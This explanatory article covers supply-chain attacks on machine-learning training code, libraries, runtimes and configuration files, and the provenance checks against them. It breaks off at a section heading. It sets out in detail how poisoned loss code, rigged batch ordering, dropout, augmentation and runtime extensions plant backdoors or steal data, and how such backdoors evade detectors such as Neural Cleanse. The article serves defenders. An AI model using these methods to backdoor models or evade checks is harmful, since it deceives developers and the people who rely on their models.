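# Supply-chain attacks on machine-learning training code and configuration files, and the provenance checks against them

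## What is a training setup made of, and who can change it?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from numbers called weights, which a training run sets by working through examples. Training a large model from scratch costs more than most organisations can afford, so most people who train models start with one that somebody else has published and train it a little further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. They also borrow the training code, the libraries it depends on and the configuration files that control it, much of it from strangers. A supply-chain attacker exploits this borrowing by tampering with something the victim will later fetch and use, rather than attacking the victim's own computers directly.

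The training setup is everything that determines a training run: code, configuration, libraries, data, starting weights and hardware settings. An artefact is any file or package that passes from one party to another, such as a library release or a set of weights.

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that open models carry significant supply-chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them. An attacker might swap a model for malware, or somebody might train a model with a vulnerable version of a library or on poisoned data. Their conference slides, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, adapt a diagram that software engineers use for ordinary packages, replacing the build step with training. The diagram marks eight points of attack. An attacker can slip a change into the source code, break into the repository that stores it, or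 get the producer to train from a modified copy. They can also compromise a library, the training process or the site that hosts the finished model, upload a modified model, or get a user to choose a bad one. The diagram shows how many attacks are possible besides poisoning the training data, which researchers had already studied at length.

Developers reuse published models on a large scale. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the main site for sharing models, reported in March that the site had more than two million public models. In a later report, which Constellation Research quotes, it counted 151,448 models made by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise adapting Qwen, the model family that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. Roughly 180 to 210 more appeared each day through the first seven months of 2026. These counts depend heavily on the rule for inclusion, and Alibaba itself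 claims more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 2,875 of the 1.88 million models on the site drew 49.6% of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, so a bad change to one of those models would reach many users.

### One fine-tuning job, from download to deployment

Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts incoming letters into "urgent" and "routine". Its developer installs PyTorch, a library that does the arithmetic of training, and Transformers, a library for loading published models. She copies a public training script and its configuration file, a file of settings that determine what a program loads, builds and runs. She downloads a small language model with its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into numbered pieces) and adds a public collection of letters to the firm's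 own. All of this runs inside a container image, a ready-made bundle of operating-system files and installed software. When the results look good, she copies the new weights to a server, and the model starts sorting letters.

| What she takes from outside | What it settles | Who can change it | What she would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | The arithmetic of training; how files load | Maintainers, anyone who takes over a maintainer's account, and the maintainers of further libraries that each one pulls in | Little. Without exact versions, the install command may fetch a newer release |
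| Training script | What counts as an error, which examples the model sees, what the run saves | The owner of the code repository and contributors whose changes the owner accepts | A changed line, if she reads the code and has an older copy |
| Configuration file | The model's shape, the speed of learning, which components to load | The script's owner, the model's publisher, anyone who repackages the model | A changed line, in a file that few people read closely |
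| Starting weights | What the model can do before fine-tuning | The publisher, repackagers, the hosting site | Nothing by reading, since the file is a mass of numbers |
| Tokenizer | Which numbers stand for which text | The same people as for the weights | Gross errors in the output; small edits to rare pieces could pass |
| Public data | What the examples teach | The dataset's owner, and sometimes the owners of the web pages it points to | Little, unless she compares it with an earlier copy |
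| Container image | The software beneath everything else | The image's builder, the builders of the images it extends, the hosting site | Little. The same name can lead to new contents |

The last part of the setup is the hardware settings, such as the number of graphics processors and the precision of the arithmetic. She chooses most of these herself, although a borrowed configuration file may set some of them.

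The "little" in the last column is largely due to fetching things by name. The owner of a name can point it at something new between a test run and the real one. Public data can have a similar problem. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that the "open data" a developer publishes is sometimes only a list of web addresses that the developer does not control. Two people who download the dataset a year apart may then train on different examples, even without a break-in.

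The weights often come through a middleman. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage the well-known base models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, one such community account had 16.4% of downloads, ahead of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's own account with 9.6%. Nothing suggests that these intermediaries are dishonest, but each handles the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration file, and each adds an account that an attacker could steal. Users also have less to check a model against, because the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author and that nobody has tampered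 with it.

The chain can extend beyond the insurer. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes producers, distributors and consumers of models, and notes that a consumer who makes a derived model also becomes a producer. If the developer publishes her letter-sorter, any problem in her starting weights may be passed on under her firm's name. Stalnaker (2025), in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, adds that the chain branches and can loop, because one model's output can end up in the dataset for the next.

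### Changing the model and taking over the machine

A tampered artefact can do two kinds of damage. It can change what the model learns, so that the training run finishes normally but produces a model with behaviour the attacker chose. It can also run hostile code on the training machine, which may let the attacker steal passwords, copy the firm's correspondence or use the processors for other work. In that case the attacker may have no interest in the model.

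*Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes attacks that put innocuous-looking code into a Python library to target the models that depend on it. Attacks can also target the machine, and the standard example uses pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it, so anyone who loads pickled weights without safeguards is running a program from whoever made the file. A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights without allowing such instructions.

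An attacker who controls the training machine can also control the model, because hostile code on the machine can rewrite the data or the weights. An attacker who wants only to change the model doesn't need to open a network connection or start a suspicious process, the activity that security software looks for. Rebuilding the machine and replacing its passwords deals with the intruder but doesn't fix a corrupted model, and retraining the model does nothing about stolen passwords.

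Public evidence is much better for danger to the machine. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them in 5,040 code repositories. One model, a small sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 repositories. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to safetensors, and five repositories shipped container images that included the original.

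Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how code loads such models. They found 533 places where a program loaded a flagged file in a way that could run hidden instructions. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard, and in the other 261, the developer had left out or switched off one that existed. These counts measure exposure and do not show that any attack followed, and the most frequently referenced model was a test file that Hugging Face provides. The database has a category for backdoors, meaning hidden changes to a model's architecture that manipulate its output, but none of the 289 models in this part of the study carried that flag. Such models may be rare in everyday code, or scanners, which are good at spotting dangerous instructions in a file, may be bad at spotting dangerous behaviour in a model.

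### Why an accuracy test can miss a changed model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that stays inactive until a trigger appears. The trigger is usually a feature of the input, such as a phrase or a patch of pixels, though in some quantum attacks it is an entry in a configuration file. Researchers describe a backdoored model by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy when no trigger is present, and its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker wants.

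Suppose somebody has tampered with the insurer's training script so that the model labels any letter containing the phrase "as per our lilac folder" as routine. The developer tests the finished model on 1,000 letters that she set aside. It sorts 940 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker inserts the phrase into 200 urgent letters, and the model labels 190 of them routine, so the attack success rate is 95%. The developer's test doesn't reveal the tampering because none of her letters contains the phrase. Even if two of them had, they could have lowered her score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

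If a backdoor lowers clean accuracy by half a point, she could not distinguish that drop from the ordinary variation between test samples anyway. With 1,000 test letters and a true accuracy of 94%, the standard error of the measured score is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1000), or about 0.75 percentage points.

More test letters would narrow that error but wouldn't help much, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger could be any sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ candidates, and trying a thousand a second would take about four thousand years. Detection methods search less naively than that, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* argues that even open access to the data and weights gives no meaningful help in detecting poisoned models. But the paper also mentions a theoretical result that a wrapper around a model can remove some poisoning attacks without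 detecting them first.

Accuracy tests will show the damage if an attacker makes the model worse overall, but the developer will probably blame her own settings or data before she suspects sabotage.

### What the checks are called

If testing the finished model is unreliable, the alternative is to control what goes into it, and engineers have a small vocabulary for that.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 characters whether the file holds ten lines of settings or a terabyte of weights, and the hash changes if any bit of the file changes. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not that they are harmless. It also gives little protection if the hash came from the same page as the file, since an attacker who can replace one can probably replace both.

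Pinning means accepting only one exact version of an artefact, identified by its hash or by its commit (the identifier a version-control system gives to one saved state of a project). A label such as "latest" does not count, because its owner can move it to a different version. Pinning protects the developer from later changes, but if the version she pinned was already bad, she will keep using it.

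A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a file's exact bytes. In CoSAI's account, the user first decides whether to trust that identity and then checks the signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues want model publishers to adopt Sigstore, a system already used to sign open-source software.

Provenance is a record of where an artefact came from and what its maker used to build it. For the letter-sorter, it would list the commit of the training script, the configuration file, the library versions, the data and the starting weights.

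An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, such as a provenance record or a test score. The statement can be false, but the signature identifies who made it. According to CoSAI, a user who discovers a false attestation therefore knows whose future statements to trust less.

Few people seem to do any of this when they load a model. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files and found no recurring pattern of use that included a hash check or any other verification of provenance, though their method finds only common patterns and could have missed a few careful projects. They also note that Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning to a specific commit but nothing enforces this, and that its dataset-loading library skips file checksums by default to save time. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers who do sign commonly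 sign the weights or the container image but leave out templates and configuration files, which they regard as code that anyone may edit.

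## How can altered training code change what a model learns?

A training run repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The code runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the answers were. It then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew. The optimiser uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Whoever writes the loss computation therefore has a great deal of influence over what the model learns. In the insurer's case, that was a stranger whose code the developer had borrowed.

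*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes code poisoning, in which an attacker changes training code so that it produces a model with behaviour the attacker chose. The attacker edits the code that computes the loss and leaves the optimiser, the learning rate and the rest of the codebase unchanged. Earlier backdoor attacks mostly relied on access to the training data or the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call their attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model, though the attacker does know the task, the general kind of data and the likely model designs.

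Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) reviewed backdoor attacks in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* and sorted them into six groups by where they enter the process. They judged that code poisoning assumes the least about the attacker's access and could reach the most victims. That ranking depends on the change getting into the code, which may well be the hard part.

### What the altered code does with each batch

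The altered code first computes the ordinary loss, exactly as before. Then it copies some or all of the examples in the batch and puts the trigger into the copies, for instance by pasting in a few pixels or inserting a phrase. It gives the copies the attacker's labels, runs the model on them and computes a second loss. Finally it adds the two losses together, each with its own coefficient, and returns the sum to the training code, which handles it like any other loss:

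ℓ_blind = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_m*

Here ℓ_m is the loss on the main task, ℓ_m* is the loss on the triggered copies, and the coefficients α₀ and α₁ are non-negative and sum to one. The optimiser lowers the sum, so the model learns both tasks. An attacker who expects the victim to run a particular backdoor detector can add a third term that penalises whatever the detector looks for. The triggered copies exist only briefly in memory, so someone who inspects the dataset on disk will find nothing wrong.

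The coefficients are hard to choose because the main task and the backdoor conflict. The main task requires the model to label an urgent letter as urgent whether or not it contains the lilac-folder phrase, while the backdoor requires the phrase to change the label. If α₁, the weight on the backdoor loss, is too large, the model performs worse on the main task, and if it is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. The right values depend on the data and the model, and a blind attacker can see neither.

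Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore have the code work out the coefficients during the run, using an existing method for training one model on several tasks, the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA). The code computes the gradient of each loss separately (call them g_m and g_m*) and picks the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise ‖α₀g_m + α₁g_m*‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither below zero

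With two losses, this can be solved by hand, giving α₀ = g_m*·(g_m* − g_m) / ‖g_m* − g_m‖², cut off at zero or one. When the value falls between those limits, a small step against the combined gradient lowers both losses by the same amount, so the attacker gets a workable compromise without measuring anything.

This example uses invented numbers for one batch of four letters. The loss on each letter is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the label in question. The phrase does not yet affect the model's output.

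| Letter | True label | p(true label) | Loss | Label on triggered copy | p(that label) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | urgent | 0.90 | 0.11 | routine | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | urgent | 0.80 | 0.22 | routine | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 3 | routine | 0.85 | 0.16 | routine | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 4 | routine | 0.70 | 0.36 | routine | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.21 | | | 1.11 |

Unaltered code would return 0.21. For the altered code, suppose the model has only two weights, with g_m = (1, 0) and g_m* = (−1, 2), so the two tasks pull the first weight in opposite directions. The difference g_m* − g_m is (−2, 2). Its squared length is 8 and its dot product with g_m* is 6, so α₀ = 6/8 = 0.75 and α₁ = 0.25. The altered code returns 0.75 × 0.21 + 0.25 × 1.11, or about 0.44, and the combined gradient is (0.5, 0.5).

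With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights fall by 0.05. To a first approximation, the ordinary loss drops from 0.21 to 0.16 and the backdoor loss from 1.11 to 1.06. If the attacker had fixed both coefficients at 0.5, the combined gradient would have been (0, 1), and the step would have cut the backdoor loss by 0.2 without changing the ordinary loss. A developer who noticed that her model wasn't improving might then investigate.

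The automatic balancing made only a small difference in an experiment with two backdoors in one model. Accuracy on the main task was 96.0% with balancing and 94.5% with three fixed, equal coefficients. (The paper's text puts the gain at 3% or more, but its table gives these figures.) With the fixed coefficients, the backdoors still worked 93% to 94% of the time. An attacker using fixed coefficients would therefore have done nearly as well on that task, though a blind attacker could not have known this in advance.

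### How well the backdoors worked

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on four kinds of task, including image classification on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Main task | Trigger | Behaviour the attacker wants | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Label as "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
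| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | Label as "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | Label as "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | A toy placed in the scene | Label as "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Either of two pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1–10% → 95% |
| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel | Identify four particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
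| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Call the review positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, too little for the insurer's test on 1,000 letters to detect. The film-review row starts at 53% because the unaltered model already classified about half of those reviews as positive.

The face counter is the weakest result and perhaps the most unpleasant. The model normally uses its five outputs ("1" to "5 or more") to count people, but when a certain pixel is dark, the same outputs stand for people's identities. An attacker who could see only a public attendance display could then tell who was in the room. At 62% accuracy it would often be wrong, but the network was small and not designed to recognise faces.

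The film-review backdoor is closer to the insurer's case because the attacker doesn't have to alter any input after training. Any reviewer who mentions the director Ed Wood triggers it by accident. During training, the altered code replaced a random part of each copied review with his name and labeled the copy positive.

The attack makes training slower and uses more memory, since each extra loss requires another pass through the model and balancing the losses requires more. To limit this, the altered code can wait until the loss has stopped falling quickly, or attack only some of the batches. In one version, it modified a tenth of the batches and replaced half the examples in each. Accuracy on clean inputs ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack. A developer who knew exactly how long training should take might still notice the slowdown, but running time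 also varies with the hardware and batch size, and few people have a reliable baseline.

### Why the unit tests passed

Programmers guard against mistakes with unit tests, short programs that run one piece of code on a known input and check the output. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at the tests in fairseq, Transformers and fast.ai, three popular codebases built on PyTorch. The tests checked the shape of the loss (for example, that it was a single number and not a list) but not its value, so 0.21 and 0.44 in the example above would both pass. The researchers then wrote a change to Transformers that introduced the film-review backdoor, and it passed every unit test in the codebase.

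Such thin tests are understandable because training on graphics processors gives slightly different numbers across machines and runs, so a test that demands an exact loss will fail even when nobody has tampered with the code. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) add in *Deep Learning Backdoors* that the malicious loss is designed to preserve normal training behaviour, so a test of whether the model still trains properly will pass.

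A better test would use a fixed tiny model and batch, and check that the code's loss matches a value computed by hand, within a small tolerance. That would catch a jump from 0.21 to 0.44, but it might miss code that adds the second loss only after the run has settled down, because the test lasts only a few seconds. A stricter test would have to imitate a late stage of training, and an attacker who read it might still find a way around it.

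Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put their change in their own copy of Transformers, where the project's reviewers never saw it, so the experiment doesn't show that code review fails. They say that inspecting the source code can discover backdoors of this kind. They worry that manual review was the only defence these projects had, and that thousands of modified copies, many of them private, have review procedures that outsiders can't assess. A reviewer who reached the relevant lines would see a function that edits inputs and relabels them, which is odd in a loss computation. But she might not reach them, because Transformers computes the loss inside each model's own class and has a great many models.

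If the altered code goes unnoticed, defenders can still try to find the backdoor in the finished model. The researchers tested the attack against one defense from each of three families, adding a term to the loss where they needed one to evade it. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that pushes every image into the same class. The attack made the model resistant to such patches, which lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and Neural Cleanse could no longer distinguish it from a clean model. SentiNet identifies which part of an image the model relies on, and evading it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The third defense limits the influence of unusual examples by clipping gradients and adding noise. The attack needed no extra term to evade it, because the backdoor loss is present in every batch and so isn't unusual.

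The backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time in all three tests. Three experiments on one image task can't establish the paper's claim that the attack can evade "any known defense", though the argument that related detectors would fail in the same way is reasonable. The tested detectors also date from 2020 or earlier.

### Comparing the computation with a trusted one

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that examines how the code computed the loss, rather than the finished model. As a framework such as PyTorch computes a loss, it records every operation and how the results feed into each other. It needs this record, called the computation graph, to calculate the gradient. The blind attack runs the model a second time on the triggered copies, which adds a branch that the graph from unaltered code lacks.

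An expert builds the computational graph for a clean version of the model, examines it, signs it, and publishes it with the model's code. During training, a checking program requires the graph behind each loss to match the signed one exactly. It has to check every step, because an attack that runs in only some steps can still succeed. Counting the loss functions in the graph would not be enough, because the attacker can write out the arithmetic of a loss without calling a loss function.

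Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype that draws and compares graphs, but they did not report its running time or measure the human effort involved. A competent person would have to examine a graph for each combination of model and loss, and again after every legitimate change. A model that takes different paths for different inputs would have no single graph to sign. The insurer would need the maintainers of Transformers to publish such graphs, because a graph that the developer generated from already altered code would contain the backdoor.

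The defence also assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and can't tamper with the trusted graph. The first assumption limits the defence, because several other parts of the training code let an attacker change the examples before they reach the model. The model then performs the same operations on different numbers, so the graph still matches.

### Batch order, dropout and augmentation

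Training code normally shuffles the examples and deals them out in random batches. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, found that an attacker can do damage by replacing the shuffle, without adding or altering a single example. To see why, write g_j for the gradient of batch j at the starting weights θ₁, H_j for the rate at which that gradient changes as the weights move, and η for the learning rate. After N batches the weights are approximately

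θ₁ − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches. In an untampered run, the order is random, which keeps that sum from pushing steadily in a harmful direction. The attacker chooses an order that makes it do so.

The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's model for this. During the first epoch (one full pass through the data), the malicious code trains a small stand-in model on the same batches. It then sorts the examples by how badly the stand-in does on them and feeds them to the victim's model in a chosen order, such as easiest to hardest.

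On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, normal training reached 90.5% accuracy. Changing the order of whole batches lowered accuracy to between 78% and 80%. In runs where the attack moved individual examples between batches, accuracy peaked at about 26% to 31% in the first epoch, before the attack had started, and then fell close to the level of guessing.

The effect varies a lot, though. In a news-classification task, changing the order of whole batches did almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss from reordering batches shrank to at most 1.6 points when the attack drew fresh batches every epoch. An attack that reduces a model to guessing is also easy to notice.

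Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor this way, though it is harder to do. Their code computes the gradient that a batch of triggered images would produce, then searches randomly drawn batches of ordinary images for one with a similar gradient. Training on that batch changes the model in nearly the same way as training on the triggered images. A flag-like trigger affecting 30% of the image succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model, and 68% at best when the attacker could not. Success varied widely between target classes. A trigger of nine white lines succeeded only 34% and 18% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. The attacker therefore can't choose the trigger as freely as in the loss attack.

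Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their training came from. One way would be to record the seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence, so that someone else could recompute the order of the training data and compare it with the order actually used.

Many networks also use randomness in dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step to prevent them from depending on each other too closely. *Dropout Attacks* (2023) introduces code that picks the neurons deliberately. It switches off the correct number and leaves the other values unchanged, so the dropout rate and the outputs look normal. For example, if the code always switched off the same neurons for urgent letters, those neurons would learn nothing about such letters. To catch this directly, a developer would have to record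 every dropped neuron after every dropout, which *Dropout Attacks* describes as too resource-intensive. The graph doesn't reveal the attack, because normal and rigged dropout appear in it as the same operation.

Image models usually also train on randomly flipped, cropped or recoloured versions of their pictures, a practice called augmentation. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, hid backdoors in the code that does this. They built three versions, one using simple image transforms, one using a generative network that produces altered images, and one using a method that composes images. On a range of image benchmarks, a malicious augmentation routine was enough to plant a backdoor even though the dataset was clean. This is roughly the first half of the blind attack, but it looks less suspicious to a reviewer because augmentation code is supposed to edit pictures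 and a loss function is not.

### Code that makes a model carry out its training data

Altered code can also make a model's weights store private data. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model, each on its own machine with its own data, and send only the updated weights to a central server. The server commonly supplies the training code too, and in this attack the server's operator is dishonest.

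The added code takes every second weight of the real model and treats them as a second, secret model that shares the same memory. The secret model takes a serial number as input and outputs an image. The code alternates between training the real model on its normal task and training the secret model to output the first private image for number 1, the second for number 2, and so on. When the server receives the trained weights, it picks out the same half, gives the secret model the serial numbers and collects the images.

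A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so Gong and colleagues write each serial number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers (49 is 34 + 13 + 2) and mark which ones it uses. Neighbouring numbers then often give the network quite different inputs. For larger pictures, the code cuts each image into blocks, which the network memorises separately.

In a test with 20 parties and CIFAR-10 images, the server recovered all 512 images it targeted, while the best competing attack recovered about 436. The copies were less accurate when the server recovered more images, scoring 1.000 for 64 images and 0.785 for 512 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

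Adding noise to the gradients helped in some cases. At the highest noise level that Gong and colleagues tried, the server still recovered 431 of the 512 images, but in a test with photographs of faces it recovered about 14 of 32. They also suggest comparing hashes of the weights before and after training, and concede that this may miss subtle changes. The problem seems worse than that, because honest training also changes the weights, so the victim can't use a changed hash to detect an attack.

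The running time looks like a better clue. Memorising 512 images added 19.2 seconds to the 32.8 seconds of normal training on 4,000 images. Gong and colleagues regard this as a way of making the theft less noticeable, but a careful participant could measure an increase of almost 60%.

The dishonest server receives the weights automatically, while someone who poisons a library would have to wait for the victim to publish the model. It is also unclear whether this method puts the insurer's letters at risk, because Gong and colleagues tested it on images and only sketch how a version for text might work.

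### Tampering underneath the training script

Most of these experiments are several years old and used small models. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that gets similar results through the runtime, the software that carries out the model's operations on a particular processor. The developer may never inspect this software. Runtimes accept outside extensions so that they can support many kinds of chip, and for speed, an extension works directly on the numbers in memory. In ONNX Runtime, the system attacked in the paper, a malicious extension can read and rewrite the gradients after the code has computed them and before the optimiser uses them.

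Altered training code can strengthen data poisoning. Normally an attacker has to poison a noticeable part of the dataset before the model learns a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the images poisoned, two standard methods succeeded only 0.9% and 10.1% of the time. In an attack that also alters the training code, an accomplice adds a faint noise-like pattern to a poisoned image, and the altered code compares every incoming image with a stored copy of that pattern. When they match, the code removes the pattern, feeds the image into the next 200 batches and multiplies the resulting gradient by five. The model behaves as if the attacker had poisoned a thousand times as many examples. With a single poisoned image, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, on the related CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet.

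The same paper has a version for language models that generate text. In this version, the extension steals training settings such as the learning rate and the batch size, which companies often keep secret because they are expensive to find. In one variant, it briefly trains the model on a few extra question-and-answer pairs after normal training ends. The model learns to answer an odd but harmless-looking question about a notebook entry with "willow", which stands for a particular learning rate. The attacker later asks the public model that question. Rahaman and colleagues recovered the settings without error in 19 combinations of model and dataset. The planted behavior is effectively a backdoor, and nothing obvious would stop an attacker from training in a more harmful answer.

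The attack works only if the victim installs the extension, and the backdoor version also needs at least one prepared image in the training data. What the extension can access depends on the system. PyTorch exposes gradients only through specific hooks, and an extension to TensorRT, which runs finished models, can read only the inputs to its own operation.

A computation-graph check like the one Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed would probably not catch this extension, because the check inspects the loss and the extension can act after the loss is computed. Checking the operations that the processor executes is also difficult, because the runtime first merges and rearranges them for speed, and the result depends on the runtime version, optimisation settings and hardware. Some attacks on quantum networks also activate their backdoors at this stage. Rahaman and colleagues point out that nobody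 keeps a public registry of what these rearranged graphs should look like, so a developer who extracted hers would have nothing to compare it with.

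## What can a malicious configuration file do in classical machine learning?

The attacks so far required somebody to write code, either in the training script or in the software underneath it. A configuration file looks safer because it holds only settings. The insurer's developer might have copied something like this:

```yaml
learning_rate: 0.00002
seed: 17
max_tokens: 512
data: letters/train
label_map:
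  legal deadline: urgent
  complaint: urgent
  renewal: routine
  enquiry: routine
base_model: example-lab/small-letter-model
optimizer:
  _target_: torch.optim.AdamW
```

An attacker who can edit this file can change three kinds of entry. Values such as the learning rate affect what the model learns, so changing them harms only the model. Pointers such as `base_model` determine what the program fetches, so the effect of changing one depends on what the attacker has put at the new location. Names such as the one after `_target_` determine which Python object or function the program uses. If the program accepts any name, the attacker can choose one that runs their commands and may take control of the machine.

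### Values that change what the model learns

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. For example, a model with one weight w and a loss of 2w² has its lowest loss at w = 0. The gradient is 4w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − 4η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, that factor is 0.6, and ten steps move w from 1 to about 0.006. With η = 0.6, the factor is −1.4, and ten steps move w from 1 to about 29. With η = 0.0001, w is still about 0.996 after ten steps.

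The developer would soon notice a learning rate that is much too large, because the loss would climb. In fine-tuning, a rate that is slightly too small is easier to miss, because the model keeps most of its original abilities. The low rate could help an attacker who also supplied the starting weights, because a backdoor hidden in them would be more likely to survive fine-tuning.

The label map is a better target. In the file above, it sorts four kinds of letter into the two classes that the model learns. Suppose the attacker changes "legal deadline" from urgent to routine, and 30 of the developer's 1,000 test letters are about legal deadlines. Her script uses the same map to label the training and test letters, so the model learns to classify legal deadlines as routine, the test counts this as correct, and her measured accuracy stays at about 94%. A test set with its own fixed labels would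 show a drop of up to three percentage points. Unlike a backdoor, this error needs no trigger, so a clerk will probably notice it once the model is in use.

Preprocessing settings control what input reaches the model. If the attacker lowers `max_tokens` from 512 to 64, the program cuts off each letter after 64 tokens, so a deadline in the closing paragraph is lost. Accuracy would probably fall, but the developer might conclude that letters are hard to sort.

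The seed gives an attacker much less control. It fixes the order of the examples, the initial values of any new weights and which units dropout removes, and changing it usually makes a small, random difference. An attacker with a copy of the data could train with hundreds of seeds and publish the one whose model does worst on a certain kind of letter, but would still be limited to what chance produced. Shumailov and colleagues did much more damage by choosing the order of the batches directly, which a seed doesn't allow.

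Of these settings, the data path gives the attacker the most control. If `data` points to a dataset the attacker prepared, the attacker can use any form of data poisoning, including backdoors with triggers.

A malware scanner has no basis for flagging these edits, because 0.00002 and 0.002 are both valid learning rates. Comparing the file with an earlier copy would reveal the change, but the developer would still have to work out which number was right.

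### Pointers to somebody else's model

Suppose an attacker changes `example-lab` to `examp1e-lab` in a configuration file, replacing the letter l with the digit 1, and publishes a model under the new name. The program downloads that model without an error, and the developer fine-tunes weights that may contain a backdoor. If the model is a pickle file, loading it can also run code on the developer's machine.

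In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) searched the configuration files of 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for risky entries of this kind. They began with simple rules that match words and patterns.

| Type of risk | What the rules look for | Repositories flagged | Share of 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Keys containing "file", or values that look like a path on the computer | 13,091 | 8.7% |
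| Website | Keys containing "url", or values that look like a web address | 1,324 | 0.9% |
| Repository | A name under the key `_name_or_path` that differs from the repository's own | 35,761 | 23.8% |

(The paper's description of the repository rule is ambiguous, but only a mismatch makes sense as a warning sign.)

The repository rule would flag many legitimate repositories. Transformers normally sets `_name_or_path` to the name of the model a developer loaded. If she fine-tunes that model and saves it under a new name, the two names differ, and the rule flags her repository.

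To sort through the flags, Ding and colleagues built a tool called CONFIGSCAN. It summarises a repository's instructions for users and gives the summary, together with the configuration file, to a language model that proposes possible vulnerabilities. Another language model scores each proposal, and the two models repeat the analysis to test whether the score rises. The researchers ran CONFIGSCAN on 1,000 of the flagged repositories. It singled out two, both of which referred to unknown repositories in their configuration files. The researchers checked the results by hand and found no security risk in the other 998.

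On those figures, 99.8% of the rules' flags were false alarms. If the 1,000 were a random sample, which the paper doesn't establish, the true share of flagged repositories that are suspicious would probably be between 0.02% and 0.7%. The three categories total 50,176 flags, so from a dozen to about 360 repositories might be suspicious, or fewer if the categories overlap.

Even the two finds may be harmless. The paper calls them malicious in its introduction, but its results section says only that they pose potential risks to people who run them. One belongs to an account named HuggingWorm, a name that suggests a security researcher's demonstration more than a serious attempt to hide.

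The experiment did not measure the rate of missed cases, because all 1,000 repositories came from the group that the rules had flagged. It also provides little support for the paper's claim of high accuracy, because only two cases were suspicious and a tool that approved everything would have been right 99.8% of the time. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The text gives 13,901 suspicious files where the table gives 13,091, and two categories list fewer flagged files than repositories containing them.

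CONFIGSCAN's rules check only for signs that a program will open a file, visit a website or fetch a repository, so they would miss an altered learning rate or label map. As the paper describes them, they also wouldn't match a function name after `_target_`.

### Names that become Python functions

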